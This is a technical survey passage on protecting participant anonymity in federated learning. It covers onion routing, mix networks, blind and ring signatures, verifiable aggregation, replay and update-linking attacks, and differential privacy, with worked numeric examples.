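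Hunkeler and Spitz also describe a 2024 design that sorts participants into groups and sends each update through a fixed number of them. The groups make paths more reliable, but a central server determines the path when a participant asks for one. Participants must therefore trust that server not to share this information with the server that receives the updates.

*UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) groups FedTor with two other onion-routing designs, FedOnion for industrial devices on 5G networks and *AEFL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) for vehicles and roadside equipment. All three hide routes or identities but still depend on a central party for registration, routing or combining the updates.

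### Forwarding by other participants

Participants can also pass updates to one another without onion encryption. In the scheme that the 2020 survey describes, a participant may send an update to another participant, the forwardee, instead of to the server. The server receives a readable update but cannot identify whose it is. It can still examine the update for signs of poisoning, which it could not do under secure aggregation.

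Forwarders could alter the updates they pass on or add their own. In *A Security-Friendly Privacy Solution for Federated Learning* (2022), Karakoç, Karaçay and colleagues at Ericsson prevent both with one-time keys. In each round, every participant generates a new key pair and asks the server to sign the public key without seeing it, which is called a blind signature.

Suppose the server's public exponent is 3, its private exponent is 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 33. The participant wants a signature on the number 4, which stands for her new public key.

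1. She picks a random number, 10, and sends the server 4 × 10³, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. The server signs by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns it.
3. She divides by 10, which here means multiplying by 10, because 10 × 10 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 280, which leaves 16.

This is the same as 4⁷, the server's ordinary signature on 4. Anyone can check it because 16³ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by the modulus. The server received only the number 7, which could have come from a different key and a different random number. Karakoç and colleagues use a variant in which the server can also add the round number to what it signs.

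The participant then signs her update with the matching private key and sends it on with the public key and the server's signature. The server accepts an update only if both signatures are valid and nobody has already used that key in the round. A forwarder who changes an update makes its signature invalid. To add a second update, a forwarder would need a second signed key, and the server issues only one per participant. A basic ring signature would also reveal changes, but it would not stop a registered forwarder from signing more than one update.

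These keys do not stop a dishonest member from sending one poisoned update. They also do not hide who asked for a key, so the anonymity set is the group that asked for one in that round. The server must use the same signing key for everyone, or it could tell participants apart by the signatures they return.

To keep forwarders from knowing whether an update began with the person who handed it over, the sender attaches a random counter and each forwarder reduces it by one. If senders pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, a forwarder who receives a 5 knows that the update came straight from the original sender. The chance that it did is one in two for a 4 and one in five for a 1. Forwarders would not have this clue if each one instead decided at random whether to deliver the update or pass it on. They can also read the updates, because the protocol does not encrypt them for the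 server, although it easily could.

Finally, a forwarder can drop an update. The 2022 protocol lets the server continue if a limited number of updates are missing. The journal version, *A security-friendly privacy-preserving solution for federated learning* (2023), adds two defences against dropped packets.

### UnlinkableDFL: a mix network run by the participants

UnlinkableDFL, by Feng and colleagues, uses decentralized federated learning, which has no central server. Participants send their updates to one another, and each calculates its own average. Each participant also works as a mix for the others.

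After training, a participant turns the model into one long list of numbers and cuts it into fragments. Each fragment records which positions in the list it covers but not who made it. The software rounds each number to 8 bits, compresses the fragment, and places it in a fixed-size packet that holds about 10 kilobytes of data. LeNet-5, a small image model, needs 7 packets this way, compared with 26 at full precision.

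The packets go into an outbox with 100 places. If real packets, including those the participant is relaying for others, don't fill the outbox, the software adds cover packets, which look the same but contain nothing useful. It shuffles the outbox and gives each packet its own delay, about a tenth of a second by default. An observer therefore can't tell from the amount of traffic whether the participant has just finished training.

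Each fragment takes its own random route through other participants. Each relay removes one layer of encryption, puts the packet into its own outbox and shuffles again. The recipient discards cover packets and sorts the real fragments by position. It then averages the values it has for each position and keeps its own values where nothing arrived.

The sender needs to know that a fragment arrived, but an ordinary receipt would require a return address. Each fragment therefore carries a single-use reply block, which is an encrypted return route. The recipient attaches a receipt to the block and sends it without learning the receipt's final destination. If no receipt arrives in time, the sender resends the fragment over a new route with a new reply block.

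A ring signature does not fit easily into this system. Relays accept connections only from neighbours with valid certificates, but the fragments carry no proof of membership. One signature for the whole update would make its fragments linkable again, while a separate signature for each fragment would have to fit in every packet. A Schnorr ring signature would use about a tenth of the packet with 32 members, but would be three times as large as the packet with 1,024. A DualRing signature would fit at either ring size, but participants would have to check one for every fragment.

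### The linking attack on UnlinkableDFL

To test the design, Feng and colleagues ran 32 participants on one machine, each connected to four neighbours, with routes of up to two hops. They gave the attacker a record of every packet's time, size and visible connection. For each packet, the attacker considered every participant close enough to have sent it and weighed three clues: who was seen handing it over, who had sent something at a suitable time, and who had been sending more than usual.

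| Setup | Correct guesses | Random guessing | Processor time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.99 | 0.08 | 6.6 s |
| Mixing with one hop | 1.00 | 0.25 | 9.5 s |
| Two hops, no cover packets | 0.10 | 0.08 | 9.7 s |
| Two hops, no random delay | 0.06 | 0.08 | 296.7 s |
| Full design | 0.08 | 0.08 | 14.2 s |

With one hop, a packet goes straight from its sender to a neighbour, so shuffling and cover packets do not help. A second hop provides nearly all the protection, and cover packets add a little more. Removing the delay did not help the attacker, but it made the software produce so many cover packets that processor time rose twentyfold.

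The random-guessing column reflects the size of the anonymity set. When each participant has four neighbours and packets take two hops, only 12 participants could have sent a given packet, so a random guess is right with probability 1/12, or about 0.08. A ring signature with all 32 keys would not enlarge this set for someone who can watch the network. If every participant were connected to every other, there would be 31 possible senders.

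The attacker's success rose from 0.06 to 0.11 when it took over relays by compromising a quarter of the participants. The attacker judged each packet separately, so the result doesn't show how well an observer would do by combining evidence from many packets or rounds. The content of the fragments can still reveal the sender once a recipient has decrypted them.

With the full design, a round took 40.5 seconds instead of 6.3, and each participant sent about 60 megabytes instead of 12. Most of the extra time is spent waiting. Longer routes are much slower. With five hops, it took 245 seconds on average for a fragment to arrive and its receipt to return, compared with 30 seconds for two. Two hops already reduced the attack to guessing, so there was little reason to use more against this attacker. Mixing did not measurably reduce the model's accuracy. Larger models would be harder to accommodate,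 because the 1,663,370-parameter classifier would need about 160 packets for each copy even at 8 bits per parameter.

### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Feng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the observer's chance p of naming the right sender:

p ≤ γ · 2^(−H) · O^(−h)

H measures the uncertainty about the route that remains after the observer has seen all the traffic, and 2^(−H) is the probability of the most likely route. O is the number of places in an outbox, and h is the smallest number of shuffles hidden from the observer on any possible route. A packet's history consists of its sender, its route and its position in each shuffle. Feng and colleagues define γ as the largest number of possible histories that begin with the same sender.

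Suppose there are 12 possible senders, each with one equally likely route, and every route passes through one hidden shuffle of 100 packets. Each sender then has 100 possible histories, so the limit is 100 × 1/12 × 1/100, or 1/12. Doubling the outbox doubles γ and halves the last term, so the limit stays the same. Likewise, outbox size made no further difference in the experiment once routes had two hops.

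With the default settings, a packet could take 10,100 different shuffled paths, which Feng and colleagues express as 13.3 bits of entropy. The number of paths doesn't lower the observer's 1 in 12 chance of identifying the sender, because they all lead back to the same 12 people.

The proof assumes that every outbox shuffles perfectly and that nothing visible about a packet, including its timing, depends on who sent it. Real delays only approximate these conditions. By default the delays vary by about a millisecond, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this does little to disguise timing at each hop. They describe the formula as a guide for choosing settings, not as a proof of anonymity for the whole system.

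The protection also assumes a passive observer, one that can watch every connection and control some participants but can't delay, drop, alter or insert packets. An active attacker could block one participant's connection and see which fragments stop arriving, or flood a relay as in the N–1 attack. Feng and colleagues leave a formal analysis of such attacks to future work.

### FLTorrent: hiding the source among downloads

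*Privacy-preserving Chunk Scheduling in a BitTorrent Implementation of Federated Learning* (Li, Dogani and colleagues, 2026) presents FLTorrent, a system that shares updates through BitTorrent, a method in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it on to others. Every participant ends up with everyone's updates and calculates the average locally. Because participants already pass on each other's pieces, FLTorrent does not need long detours to hide where a piece came from.

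At the start of a round, each participant has only its own pieces, so whoever sends a piece is almost certainly its source. FLTorrent therefore begins with a warm-up. Each participant sends a fifth of its pieces to random participants who are not its neighbours, under temporary names. Participants then start at slightly different times. A coordinating computer called the tracker assigns the pieces they send, giving priority to senders who are not the source. Normal sharing begins once everyone holds at least a tenth of all the pieces.

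In the main test, 100 participants had 206 pieces each, so everyone needed 2,060 pieces, at least 1,854 of them from others. If a participant offers only one of its own pieces at a time and chooses at random among all the pieces it can send, the chance that a given piece it sends is its own is at most 1 in 1,855.

Actual attacks succeeded more often than this limit. Without protection, neighbours identified the source almost every time. With the full warm-up, the best attack succeeded about 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten neighbours. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can combine evidence from many transfers, while the limit applies to one. The limit also assumes that participants hold back their own pieces until they have enough others, but the tracker uses the source when nobody else has a piece. Raising the minimum number of neighbours from 5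 to 25 cut the highest success rate from 27% to 4%.

A round with FLTorrent took 1,965 seconds, only 4% longer than with ordinary BitTorrent. UnlinkableDFL made rounds more than six times as long, but it defends against a much stronger observer. FLTorrent protects participants only from other participants. It is not designed to stop someone who can watch the whole network, or to prevent updates from different rounds from being linked.

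The tracker can also identify the owner of every piece, because participants register their updates with it under their membership credentials. Li and colleagues assume that it does not share this information with any participant. An optional audit lets participants check afterwards whether the tracker set up the connections and transfers fairly, but it does not hide the owners from the tracker. This may be acceptable for a group of hospitals that all trust one operator, but it would not satisfy participants who want to stay anonymous to the organiser.

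### What an observer near the participant can see

Relays hide where an upload is going, but someone close to the phone can still see that the phone is sending data. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attacker at a wireless access point who records the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets. The attacker separates the traffic by device and tries to identify the type of model each device is training. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) investigates the same traffic patterns, which vary because each type of model uses a device's processor and network differently.

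*FLINT* (2026) describes an attack that infers which type of model a phone is training, without access to the network traffic. On 5G networks, a base station broadcasts scheduling information that tells phones when to send and receive. An attacker can record it with a radio receiver and infer the model type from its pattern over time.

These attacks matter in medical studies where taking part is itself sensitive, even though they don't read updates or break ring signatures. If only one local study uses a certain kind of model, an attacker who recognises the model could learn who is in the study. Fixed-size packets and steady cover traffic should make this harder, but a phone would have to keep sending packets when it was not training, which would use more battery and data.

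### What participation times reveal over many rounds

Even a perfect mix network can hide a participant only among the people who were online in the same round. Suppose 1,000 people are registered and each takes part in 30% of rounds, at random. The server links a series of updates that probably came from one person, perhaps because their content is similar, and it has a record of who was online each time. After the first update, about 300 people are candidates. About 90 of them were also online for the second update, and 27 for the third. After six updates, on average less than one other person was online for all of them.

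The attack requires a way to link updates and a record of who was present. FLTorrent makes linking harder by giving participants new names and neighbours in each round, but its guarantee does not cover this attack. Brennaf's three-stage design keeps the record from the server by sending the request for the model through a proxy. *Secured Anonymous Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Pervasive Healthcare* (Brennaf, 2026) develops this design into a system that uses proxies to exchange keys, download the model and upload the update. It also lists participation timing among the things that can identify people.

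Hiding the download matters within a single round too. If a slow phone always takes four minutes to train and downloads the model directly from the server at 9:00, an anonymous update that arrives at 9:04 is probably from that phone. Participants can reduce this risk by waiting a random time before uploading, or by all uploading at the end of the round.

The most thorough way to hide who took part in a round is for every device to send something every time. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) considers having devices with nothing to contribute send encoded zeros, which do not affect the total. However, if a round needs 300 updates of 6.7 megabytes and 100,000 phones are registered, this would raise traffic from 2 gigabytes to 670 gigabytes. The paper instead proposes relays like those used in onion routing, and suggests that devices also use them to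 download their instructions.

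## A complete design for mobile devices

In December 2022, Yang and colleagues described in *IEEE Wireless Communications* a framework that combines anonymous routing and ring signatures for phones and cars on 5G. In their main example, autonomous cars train a shared driving model on data from their own trips. The framework also lets the cars check the server's arithmetic and rewards those with useful data.

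### What the design assumes

The framework has a server, a set of registered participants and a key centre that issues their keys. Yang and colleagues make these assumptions about each party and about outside attackers:

| Party | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Participants | Do not maliciously submit fake parameters, but may try to learn other participants' private information |
| Server | May return a wrong result out of laziness, and is curious about participants |
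| Outside attackers | May try to recover private data from parameters, or pose as participants and send fake ones |
| Key centre | Is fully trusted, takes no part in training and goes offline after setup |

The ring signature is therefore there only to keep outsiders from contributing.

Yang and colleagues call the server semi-honest, which usually means that it follows every step but tries to learn from what it sees. Their server may also skip work and make up a result. This is closer to what Korneev and Ramon (2024) call a forger in *SoK*, a survey of ways to check the computations in federated learning.

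### One round of training

Before training starts, the key centre creates a key pair for each participant and sends it to them. It publishes all the public keys, together with a special hash function H that the cars use to check the server. Each round then works as follows:

1. Each car downloads the current parameters and trains the model on its own data.
2. It picks some public keys from the published list, adds its own and makes a ring signature on its new parameters.
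3. It sends the parameters, the signature and the ring's public keys to the server through an anonymous network.
4. It computes H of its parameters and sends the result to all the other cars.
5. The server checks the signatures and averages the parameters.
6. Unless the model has converged, the cars download the average, check it against the hashes and train again.

Yang and colleagues leave the choice of ring signature scheme and anonymous network open, so the strength of the protection depends on which ones the operator picks. They describe anonymous routing only for uploads, so direct downloads could still reveal participants to the server.

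The key centre is a weak point because it creates the private keys itself, so anyone who broke into it could sign as any car. The cars could avoid this by generating their own keys and registering only the public ones. The centre also can't stay offline as planned, because participants later have to ask it for the keys that unlock their rewards.

### How the cars check the server's sum

An ordinary hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of the numbers that went into it. A homomorphic hash does, so the cars can use it to check the server's sum without seeing one another's parameters. Wan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Federated Matrix Factorization*, give a standard formula:

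H(x) = g₁^x₁ · g₂^x₂ · … · g_d^x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the parameters, and g₁ to g_d are public random numbers, one for each parameter. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product of several cars' hashes is the hash of their summed parameters. Finding two different lists of parameters with the same hash is about as hard as computing a private key from a public one.

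Suppose three cars train a model with two parameters, using g₁ = 2, g₂ = 3 and taking remainders after dividing by 23. The parameters must be whole numbers, so real systems first multiply them by a large constant and round.

| Car | Parameters | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2¹ × 3² → 18 |
| B | (4, 1) | 2⁴ × 3¹ → 2 |
| C | (2, 2) | 2² × 3² → 13 |
| Sum | (7, 5) | 2⁷ × 3⁵ → 8 |

The product of the three hashes is 18 × 2 × 13 = 468, which also leaves a remainder of 8. If a lazy server leaves out car C and returns (5, 3), the hash of its result is 13 instead of 8, so the cars can detect the error.

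The published check has a mistake. The server sends back the average, but the cars compare its hash with the combined hashes, which match the sum. The server should instead publish the sum and the number of uploads, so that each car can check the sum and compute the average itself.

Dropouts can also make an honest server look dishonest. This happens if car C sends out its hash but loses its connection before uploading, so the server returns (5, 3). Yang and colleagues argue that their framework copes well with dropouts because participants only need to communicate with the server, but the hash step requires every car to contact every other car. With 1,000 cars, that is 999,000 deliveries per round. The server could solve the dropout problem by publishing a list of the hashes it counted. Each car would check the sum against that list and confirm that its own hash was on it.

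The hash takes one exponentiation per parameter, so larger models take longer to hash. Yang and colleagues do not include this step in their timings. Korneev and Ramon describe a way to reduce the work, taken from VeriFL, an earlier protocol for checking a server's sums. Participants wait for several rounds and hash one random combination of the server's results, instead of hashing the result in every round. They then compare this hash with the same combination of the participants' hashes.

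### Rewards for useful data

Participants may not want to spend battery power and computing time on a model that everyone receives anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore give better models to those who contribute more, which they prefer to payment.

Before joining, a user trains a model on their own data, and an incentive centre tests it. They use secure two-party computation, which calculates a joint result from private inputs, so the centre learns the model's accuracy without seeing its parameters, and the user does not see the test data. The centre then converts the accuracy into a contribution weight.

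After the shared model is finished, the centre grades it, for example from A to D, and encrypts it. Users with any grade can open a D-level model, but only those with an A or B can open a B-level one. Participants earn credit according to their contribution weight, the model's grade and how often others use it.

The centre sets the weight before training, so it does not need to know who sent which update. But a car could free-ride by passing the test with a good model and uploading nothing. It would still collect credit, because nobody can tell whose upload is missing.

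### Tests on handwritten digits

Yang and colleagues tested the framework on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The model was a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Participants who trained only on their own images got much lower accuracy than those who trained together, and accuracy rose as more participants joined.

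In a second test, a malicious sender tried to corrupt the model. Without a membership check, accuracy could fall sharply. Yang and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves but do not state them in the text.

The attacker in this test represents an outsider without a registered key, so the membership check rejects its updates by design. The result shows how much damage an impostor can do if the server accepts its updates. The test does not measure how hard the signature is to forge, or what happens when the attacker has a valid key. The experiments also did not test whether an observer could identify senders.

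Yang and colleagues report these computing times for ring signatures:

| Public keys in the ring | Time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0165 s |
| 10 | 0.0192 s |
| 100 | 0.056 s |

These figures fit a fixed time of about 0.015 seconds plus 0.0004 seconds per key. At that rate, signing with a ring of 1,000 keys would take about 0.4 seconds, which is short compared with training a model. The server has more to do because it checks every car's signature. If checking takes as long as signing and all 1,000 cars use the full ring, the server would need about seven minutes per round on one processor. With rings of 100 keys, it would need less than one minute.

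### The comparison with encryption

Yang and colleagues compare these times with those for Paillier encryption, a form of homomorphic encryption that lets the server add up participants' encrypted parameters without decrypting them. In their test, encrypting one parameter took about 0.037 seconds. A linear regression with ten inputs has ten weights and a bias, so encrypting its parameters takes about 11 × 0.037 = 0.407 seconds.

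They then consider a neural network layer with 300 inputs and 100 outputs. They count 330,100 parameters, which would take 12,214 seconds, or nearly three and a half hours. But such a layer has 30,100 parameters (300 × 100 weights and 100 biases). The correct time is about 1,114 seconds, or less than 19 minutes.

Even the corrected time is about 20,000 times as long as it takes to make a ring signature with 100 keys, but the gap depends heavily on the encryption method and the software. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) cites a Paillier test that took 3,111 seconds for 900,000 parameters, about a tenth of Yang's time per parameter. In *SenseCrypt*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured a Paillier time per parameter about ten times as long as Yang's. Encrypting 10,000 parameters took them 3,926 seconds with Paillier and 0.026 seconds with CKKS, a newer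 scheme that packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted package.

The table applies each of these speeds to the layer with 30,100 parameters:

| Method | Time for the layer |
|---|---|
| Paillier, at the speed in *SenseCrypt* | 11,817 s |
| Paillier, at the speed in Yang and colleagues | 1,114 s |
| Paillier, at the speed in *Co-Utility* | 104 s |
| Packed CKKS, at the speed in *SenseCrypt* | about 0.08 s |
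| Ring signature with 100 keys | 0.056 s |

The tests ran on different equipment, so small differences in timing are not very meaningful. But packed encryption takes about as long as the ring signature, which removes most of the speed advantage that Yang and colleagues claim. They object that batch encryption can only handle a limited number of parameters at a time. A large model therefore needs several batches, but this still avoids the time needed to encrypt every parameter separately.

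Packing does not suit every system. SenseCrypt uses Paillier because each participant encrypts only its most sensitive parameters. These differ between participants, so the positions in their packages would not line up. The schemes also differ in how much data they add. A Paillier ciphertext in this test is 768 bytes, so the layer would grow from 120 kilobytes to 23 megabytes. A CKKS package is about 333 kilobytes even if it contains only one number. A ring signature for a ring of 100 adds at most a few kilobytes.

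The larger problem with the comparison is that homomorphic encryption hides an update's contents, while a ring signature and an anonymous network hide only the sender's identity.

### Replaying an old upload

Yang and colleagues do not discuss the next three attacks, which follow from an analysis of the protocol as they published it.

The protocol's ring signature covers the parameters but not the round number, so an outsider can record an upload in round 2 and resend it in round 20 with a signature that is still valid. The attacker needs no key, although the signature was meant to stop outsiders without one. Encrypting uploads for the server may not help, because the attacker can resend the encrypted package without reading it.

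Suppose a parameter has moved from 0.50 in round 2 to 0.80 in round 20. Ten cars upload 0.80, and the attacker resends ten old uploads of 0.50. The average drops to 0.65, which undoes half the progress.

A server can exploit the same gap. Korneev and Ramon warn that in some schemes that use signatures to check the server's sum, the server can add up signed values from earlier rounds and still pass the check.

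The fix is to include the round number and the training task in the signed digest. The server then rejects uploads from other rounds and exact copies from the same round. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) requires signatures to cover the session and round for this reason. VeilFL (Mishra and colleagues) ties each upload to a public record containing the round number, a digest of the model and the time window for uploads. It accepts only one such record per round, so the servers can't run two versions of the same round.

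*Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, shows that missing round numbers can also endanger privacy. Some participants in that protocol help the server remove masks. If they can't tell which round a request belongs to, a dishonest server can collect the pieces it needs under different round numbers and recover one participant's update. Flamingo prevents this by including the round number in the messages participants sign.

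*Chu-ko-nu* (2024) adds both a timestamp and the round number. In an anonymous system, the round number alone is safer, because precise timestamps could link all of a car's uploads if its clock is always three seconds fast.

### Sending many updates with one key

A basic ring signature does not reveal whether two updates came from the same key. Yang and colleagues assume that registered cars behave honestly, but an outsider could steal a key from one of them. With 100 honest uploads and 50 from the stolen key, the attacker controls a third of the average.

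The server might detect that it has received 150 uploads from 100 registered cars, but it can't identify which 50 to discard or which key to cancel. Limiting the round to the first 100 uploads would make things worse, because the attacker could send its updates early and shut out honest cars.

The solution is a signature that reveals when someone uses the same key twice in one round but does not link uploads from different rounds. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026), a design for object detection in traffic, uses group signatures with this property. Roadside units check each vehicle's update and can reject a second one from the same vehicle without learning which vehicle it is. Lesaignoux and colleagues recommend the same kind of signature, and VeilFL gives each participant a pseudonym that changes every round. Linkable ring signatures can have the same property without a group manager. With any of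 these methods, the thief can send only one update per round.

### Matching a hash to its sender

The homomorphic hash creates the most direct threat to anonymity. Each car sends its parameters to the server anonymously, but it also sends a hash of them to the other cars, and Yang and colleagues do not say that this second message is anonymous. If the hash arrives under the car's name or from its usual address, every recipient knows whose it is.

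A server that works with just one of those recipients can identify every sender. In the example with three cars, the server receives (1, 2) through the anonymous network and computes the hash, 18. The recipient reports that car A sent out 18. The server can then trace the update to car A, regardless of the number of relays or the size of the ring. With 100 cars, the server computes 100 hashes and matches each one to its sender.

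*Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022) describes a related flaw in VeriFL. The same parameters always give the same hash, so an attacker who knows that a participant's update has only a few possible values can hash each one and see which matches. In Yang's framework, the server doesn't need to guess, because it already has the parameters.

Guo's repair adds random masks to the parameters before hashing them and removes the masks only from the total. This works in VeriFL because the server never receives an unmasked individual update. Yang's server does, so it would also need a secure aggregation protocol, which would add the exchanges between devices that Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

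Wan and colleagues hide each hash in a commitment and open it after the server has published the result. In Yang's framework, this would only delay the match, because the server could still compare the hashes once the cars opened their commitments.

In the design by Lesaignoux and colleagues, participants publish commitments instead of revealing the hashes. The commitments include fresh random numbers, so other participants can't test guesses about the parameters. Others can also add the commitments together to check the server's work. But the server receives the random numbers along with the parameters, so it can match each commitment to its update. If a car published its commitment under its own name, the server could still identify the car.

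The cars therefore need to send the hash or commitment anonymously too. Each car could put it in the same package as its parameters and cover both with one ring signature. A public bulletin board, where nobody can change or delete entries, would then show the hashes or commitments with their signatures. Lesaignoux and colleagues use such a board and also suggest an anonymous broadcast channel. Random commitments are better for the public entries, because others could test guesses about an update against plain hashes. The board would also replace the 999,000 deliveries between cars, and each car could check that its own entry was there.

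### Fake parameters from registered participants

With these repairs, an outsider without a key can't reuse old uploads, and each key counts only once per round. A registered participant can still send one fake update in every round. Yang and colleagues list this as an open issue that, as far as they know, no study has solved.

Yang and colleagues point out that earlier defences judge participants only by the parameters they submit, so they can mistake an honest participant for a dishonest one. A car that drives mostly on snow, for example, may send parameters that look very different from those of cars in a warm city. Rejecting them would be unfair to the car's owner and could leave the model worse at driving on snow. Yang and colleagues also warn that this filtering may lead to overfitting, where a model does well on its training data but poorly on new data. They suggest zero-knowledge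 proofs as a possible solution, because a participant could use one to prove something about an update without revealing anything else.

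## How the content of an update can identify its sender

The 2022 design for phones and cars assumes that parameters reveal nothing private once the server can't tell whose they are. If its anonymous network and ring signatures work perfectly, the server receives a shuffled set of readable updates in every round, each with proof of membership but no name or address. The server can still compare these updates with one another and with those from earlier rounds. If a participant's updates resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, the server can group the updates from all rounds by participant.

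Orekondy and colleagues reported in *Gradient-Leaks* (2018) that updates carried traces of how each user captures and generates data. An attacker with a limited amount of other data about the users could identify their devices.

### Why one participant's updates resemble each other

The division that recovered a patient's record relied on a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs x by weights W and adds biases b. If L is the model's error on the record, the rule for all the weights at once is

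dL/dW = dL/db · xᵀ

Here xᵀ is the list of inputs written as a row. Recovering a record requires undoing this multiplication exactly, but two updates can be linked if they merely point in similar directions.

The usual measure of how closely two lists of numbers align is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two gradients of the form above, this cosine equals the cosine between the bias gradients times the cosine between the inputs. Suppose the bias gradients always point the same way. A participant whose inputs are (3, 1) in one round and (4, 1) in the next sends two gradients with a cosine of 13 / (√10 × √17), or 0.997. A gradient from another participant, whose inputs are (1, 3), has a cosine of 0.6 with the first participant's (3, 1) gradient.

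When a participant trains on many records, the gradient is an average of such products. No single record stands out, but the average still reflects the inputs that the participant's data usually produces. Someone who writes mainly about ice hockey keeps producing similar inputs to the inner layers of a language model. Those inputs also depend on the earlier layers, so they become less alike over time as the shared model changes.

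### Matching updates from one round to the next

Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Fingerprint Attack*, turned this resemblance into an attack on shuffled updates. Their server follows the protocol, and an honest shuffler removes the senders' names and mixes up the order. The attack works as follows:

1. The server keeps the updates from two successive rounds.
2. From each update it takes the gradients of some linear layers, joins them into one long list and scales the list to length 1.
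3. It computes the distance, 1 minus the cosine, between every update in the earlier round and every update in the later one.
4. It pairs the updates one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible.
5. It repeats this for the next two rounds and joins the pairs into chains, one for each participant.

Step 4 considers all the pairs together, which can correct a mistake that a simpler rule would make. Suppose the server received updates P, Q and R in one round and X, Y and Z in the next, with these distances:

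| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| R | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If the server matched the closest pair first, it would match P with X. That would leave Q with Y, a poor match, and R with Z, for a total of 0.90. Matching P with Y, Q with X and R with Z lowers the total to 0.47. Twenty participants can be matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the matching with the lowest total without trying them all.

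Xu and colleagues also tried two general clustering methods, k-means and spectral clustering. These group the updates from all rounds at once and don't assume that every participant sent exactly one update per round.

### Tests on newsgroups and conversations

The tests used a small four-layer language model that Xu and colleagues had already trained on Wikipedia text. In one test, 20 participants each held posts from a different newsgroup in the 20 Newsgroups collection. In the other, up to 70 participants each held one speaker's side of a set of conversations. Training ran for ten rounds, with every participant taking part in every round.

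The table gives the purity of the attacker's groups, which is the share of all updates that came from the most common sender in their group. Random grouping also scores above zero, and with ten updates in a group and 20 senders, some sender usually appears more than once.

| Data | Participants | Random | Spectral clustering | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 5 | 0.351 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
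| Newsgroups | 10 | 0.260 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroups | 20 | 0.206 | 0.245 | 1.000 |
| Conversations | 5 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.580 |
| Conversations | 20 | 0.206 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Conversations | 70 | 0.148 | 0.449 | 0.497 |

Matching sorted every newsgroup update correctly, but this case favoured the attacker because each participant wrote about a single topic. In the more realistic test with speakers, the attack sorted about half of the updates correctly, even with 70 people.

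The perfect score also depended on how slowly the shared model changed. Xu and colleagues set the server's learning rate, which controls how far each round moves the model, to one millionth. At ten times that rate, purity fell to 0.84, and at a hundred times, to 0.53. They point out that many systems lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the risk may be greatest then.

Matching also becomes less reliable when the server picks different participants each round, because the sender of an update may not send another in the next round. Xu and colleagues expect clustering to cope better, but on the 20 Newsgroups dataset spectral clustering barely beat random grouping. These results alone don't show that a server could track any device across rounds in a phone system that invites a few hundred of many thousands of devices.

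### From a stack of updates to a name

Linked updates work like a permanent pseudonym. Suppose one update in fifty contains something that identifies its sender, such as a phone number in a message. A server that can't link updates learns only who sent that one. But if the server has linked fifty updates from the same sender, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them identifies the sender, and the server then knows who sent all fifty.

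Without such a slip, the attacker needs outside information about the participants. Feng and colleagues tested one such attack on UnlinkableDFL, the mix network that participants run themselves. They assumed a curious recipient that decrypts the fragments addressed to it, as any recipient must, and already has a full update from the first round as a reference. From the second round on, the recipient subtracts each fragment from its own model and compares the differences by cosine distance. It groups fragments that seem to come from the same sender, then assigns each group to a participant.

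The recipient's accuracy depended on how unevenly Feng and colleagues had divided the training images. When some participants held mostly one or two kinds of image, the recipient correctly named the sender of full updates 95% to 99% of the time. When everyone held nearly the same mix, this fell to about 44%, still far better than guessing, which would be right at most about one time in 12.

Sending less of the model helped more against naming than against grouping. With the most uneven data, sending only a tenth of each update cut correct naming from 97% to 52%, but correct grouping only from 96% to 78%. The same routing had reduced an observer of the network to guessing, but a recipient who can read the fragments doesn't need to trace their route.

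Assuming that the attacker has a reference update is a strong assumption, but other information can serve the same purpose. *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2026) considers an attacker with a small set of records that resemble the target's data but are not part of it. A pharmaceutical company might have such records if it knows that a certain hospital treated some of its patients. The server runs every anonymous model on these records, and the most accurate model probably belongs to that hospital. With 20 hospitals and 100 records, this takes 2,000 predictions.

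Once the server can link each model to a hospital, it can attempt source inference, which means working out which hospital's training data contained a particular record. It looks for the model that fits the record best. If that model came from a hospital that specialises in cancer, the patient may have cancer.

These attackers only watch, but *Where Does This Data Come From?*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Xu and colleagues, considers source inference by a server that also manipulates the training process. According to *FinP*, a 2026 framework for sharing privacy risk more fairly, people whose attributes or behaviour make them outliers are especially exposed. The car that drives mostly on snow would be such an outlier, since its unusual updates are easy to recognise from one round to the next.

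### Adding noise

Participants can blur their fingerprints by adding random noise before they upload. Differential privacy is the standard way to state how much protection this gives. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs,

P(output from D) ≤ e^ε · P(output from D′) + δ

When ε is small, an observer can learn little from the output about whether the record was included. At ε = 1, adding the record can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 8, this limit rises to nearly 3,000 times.

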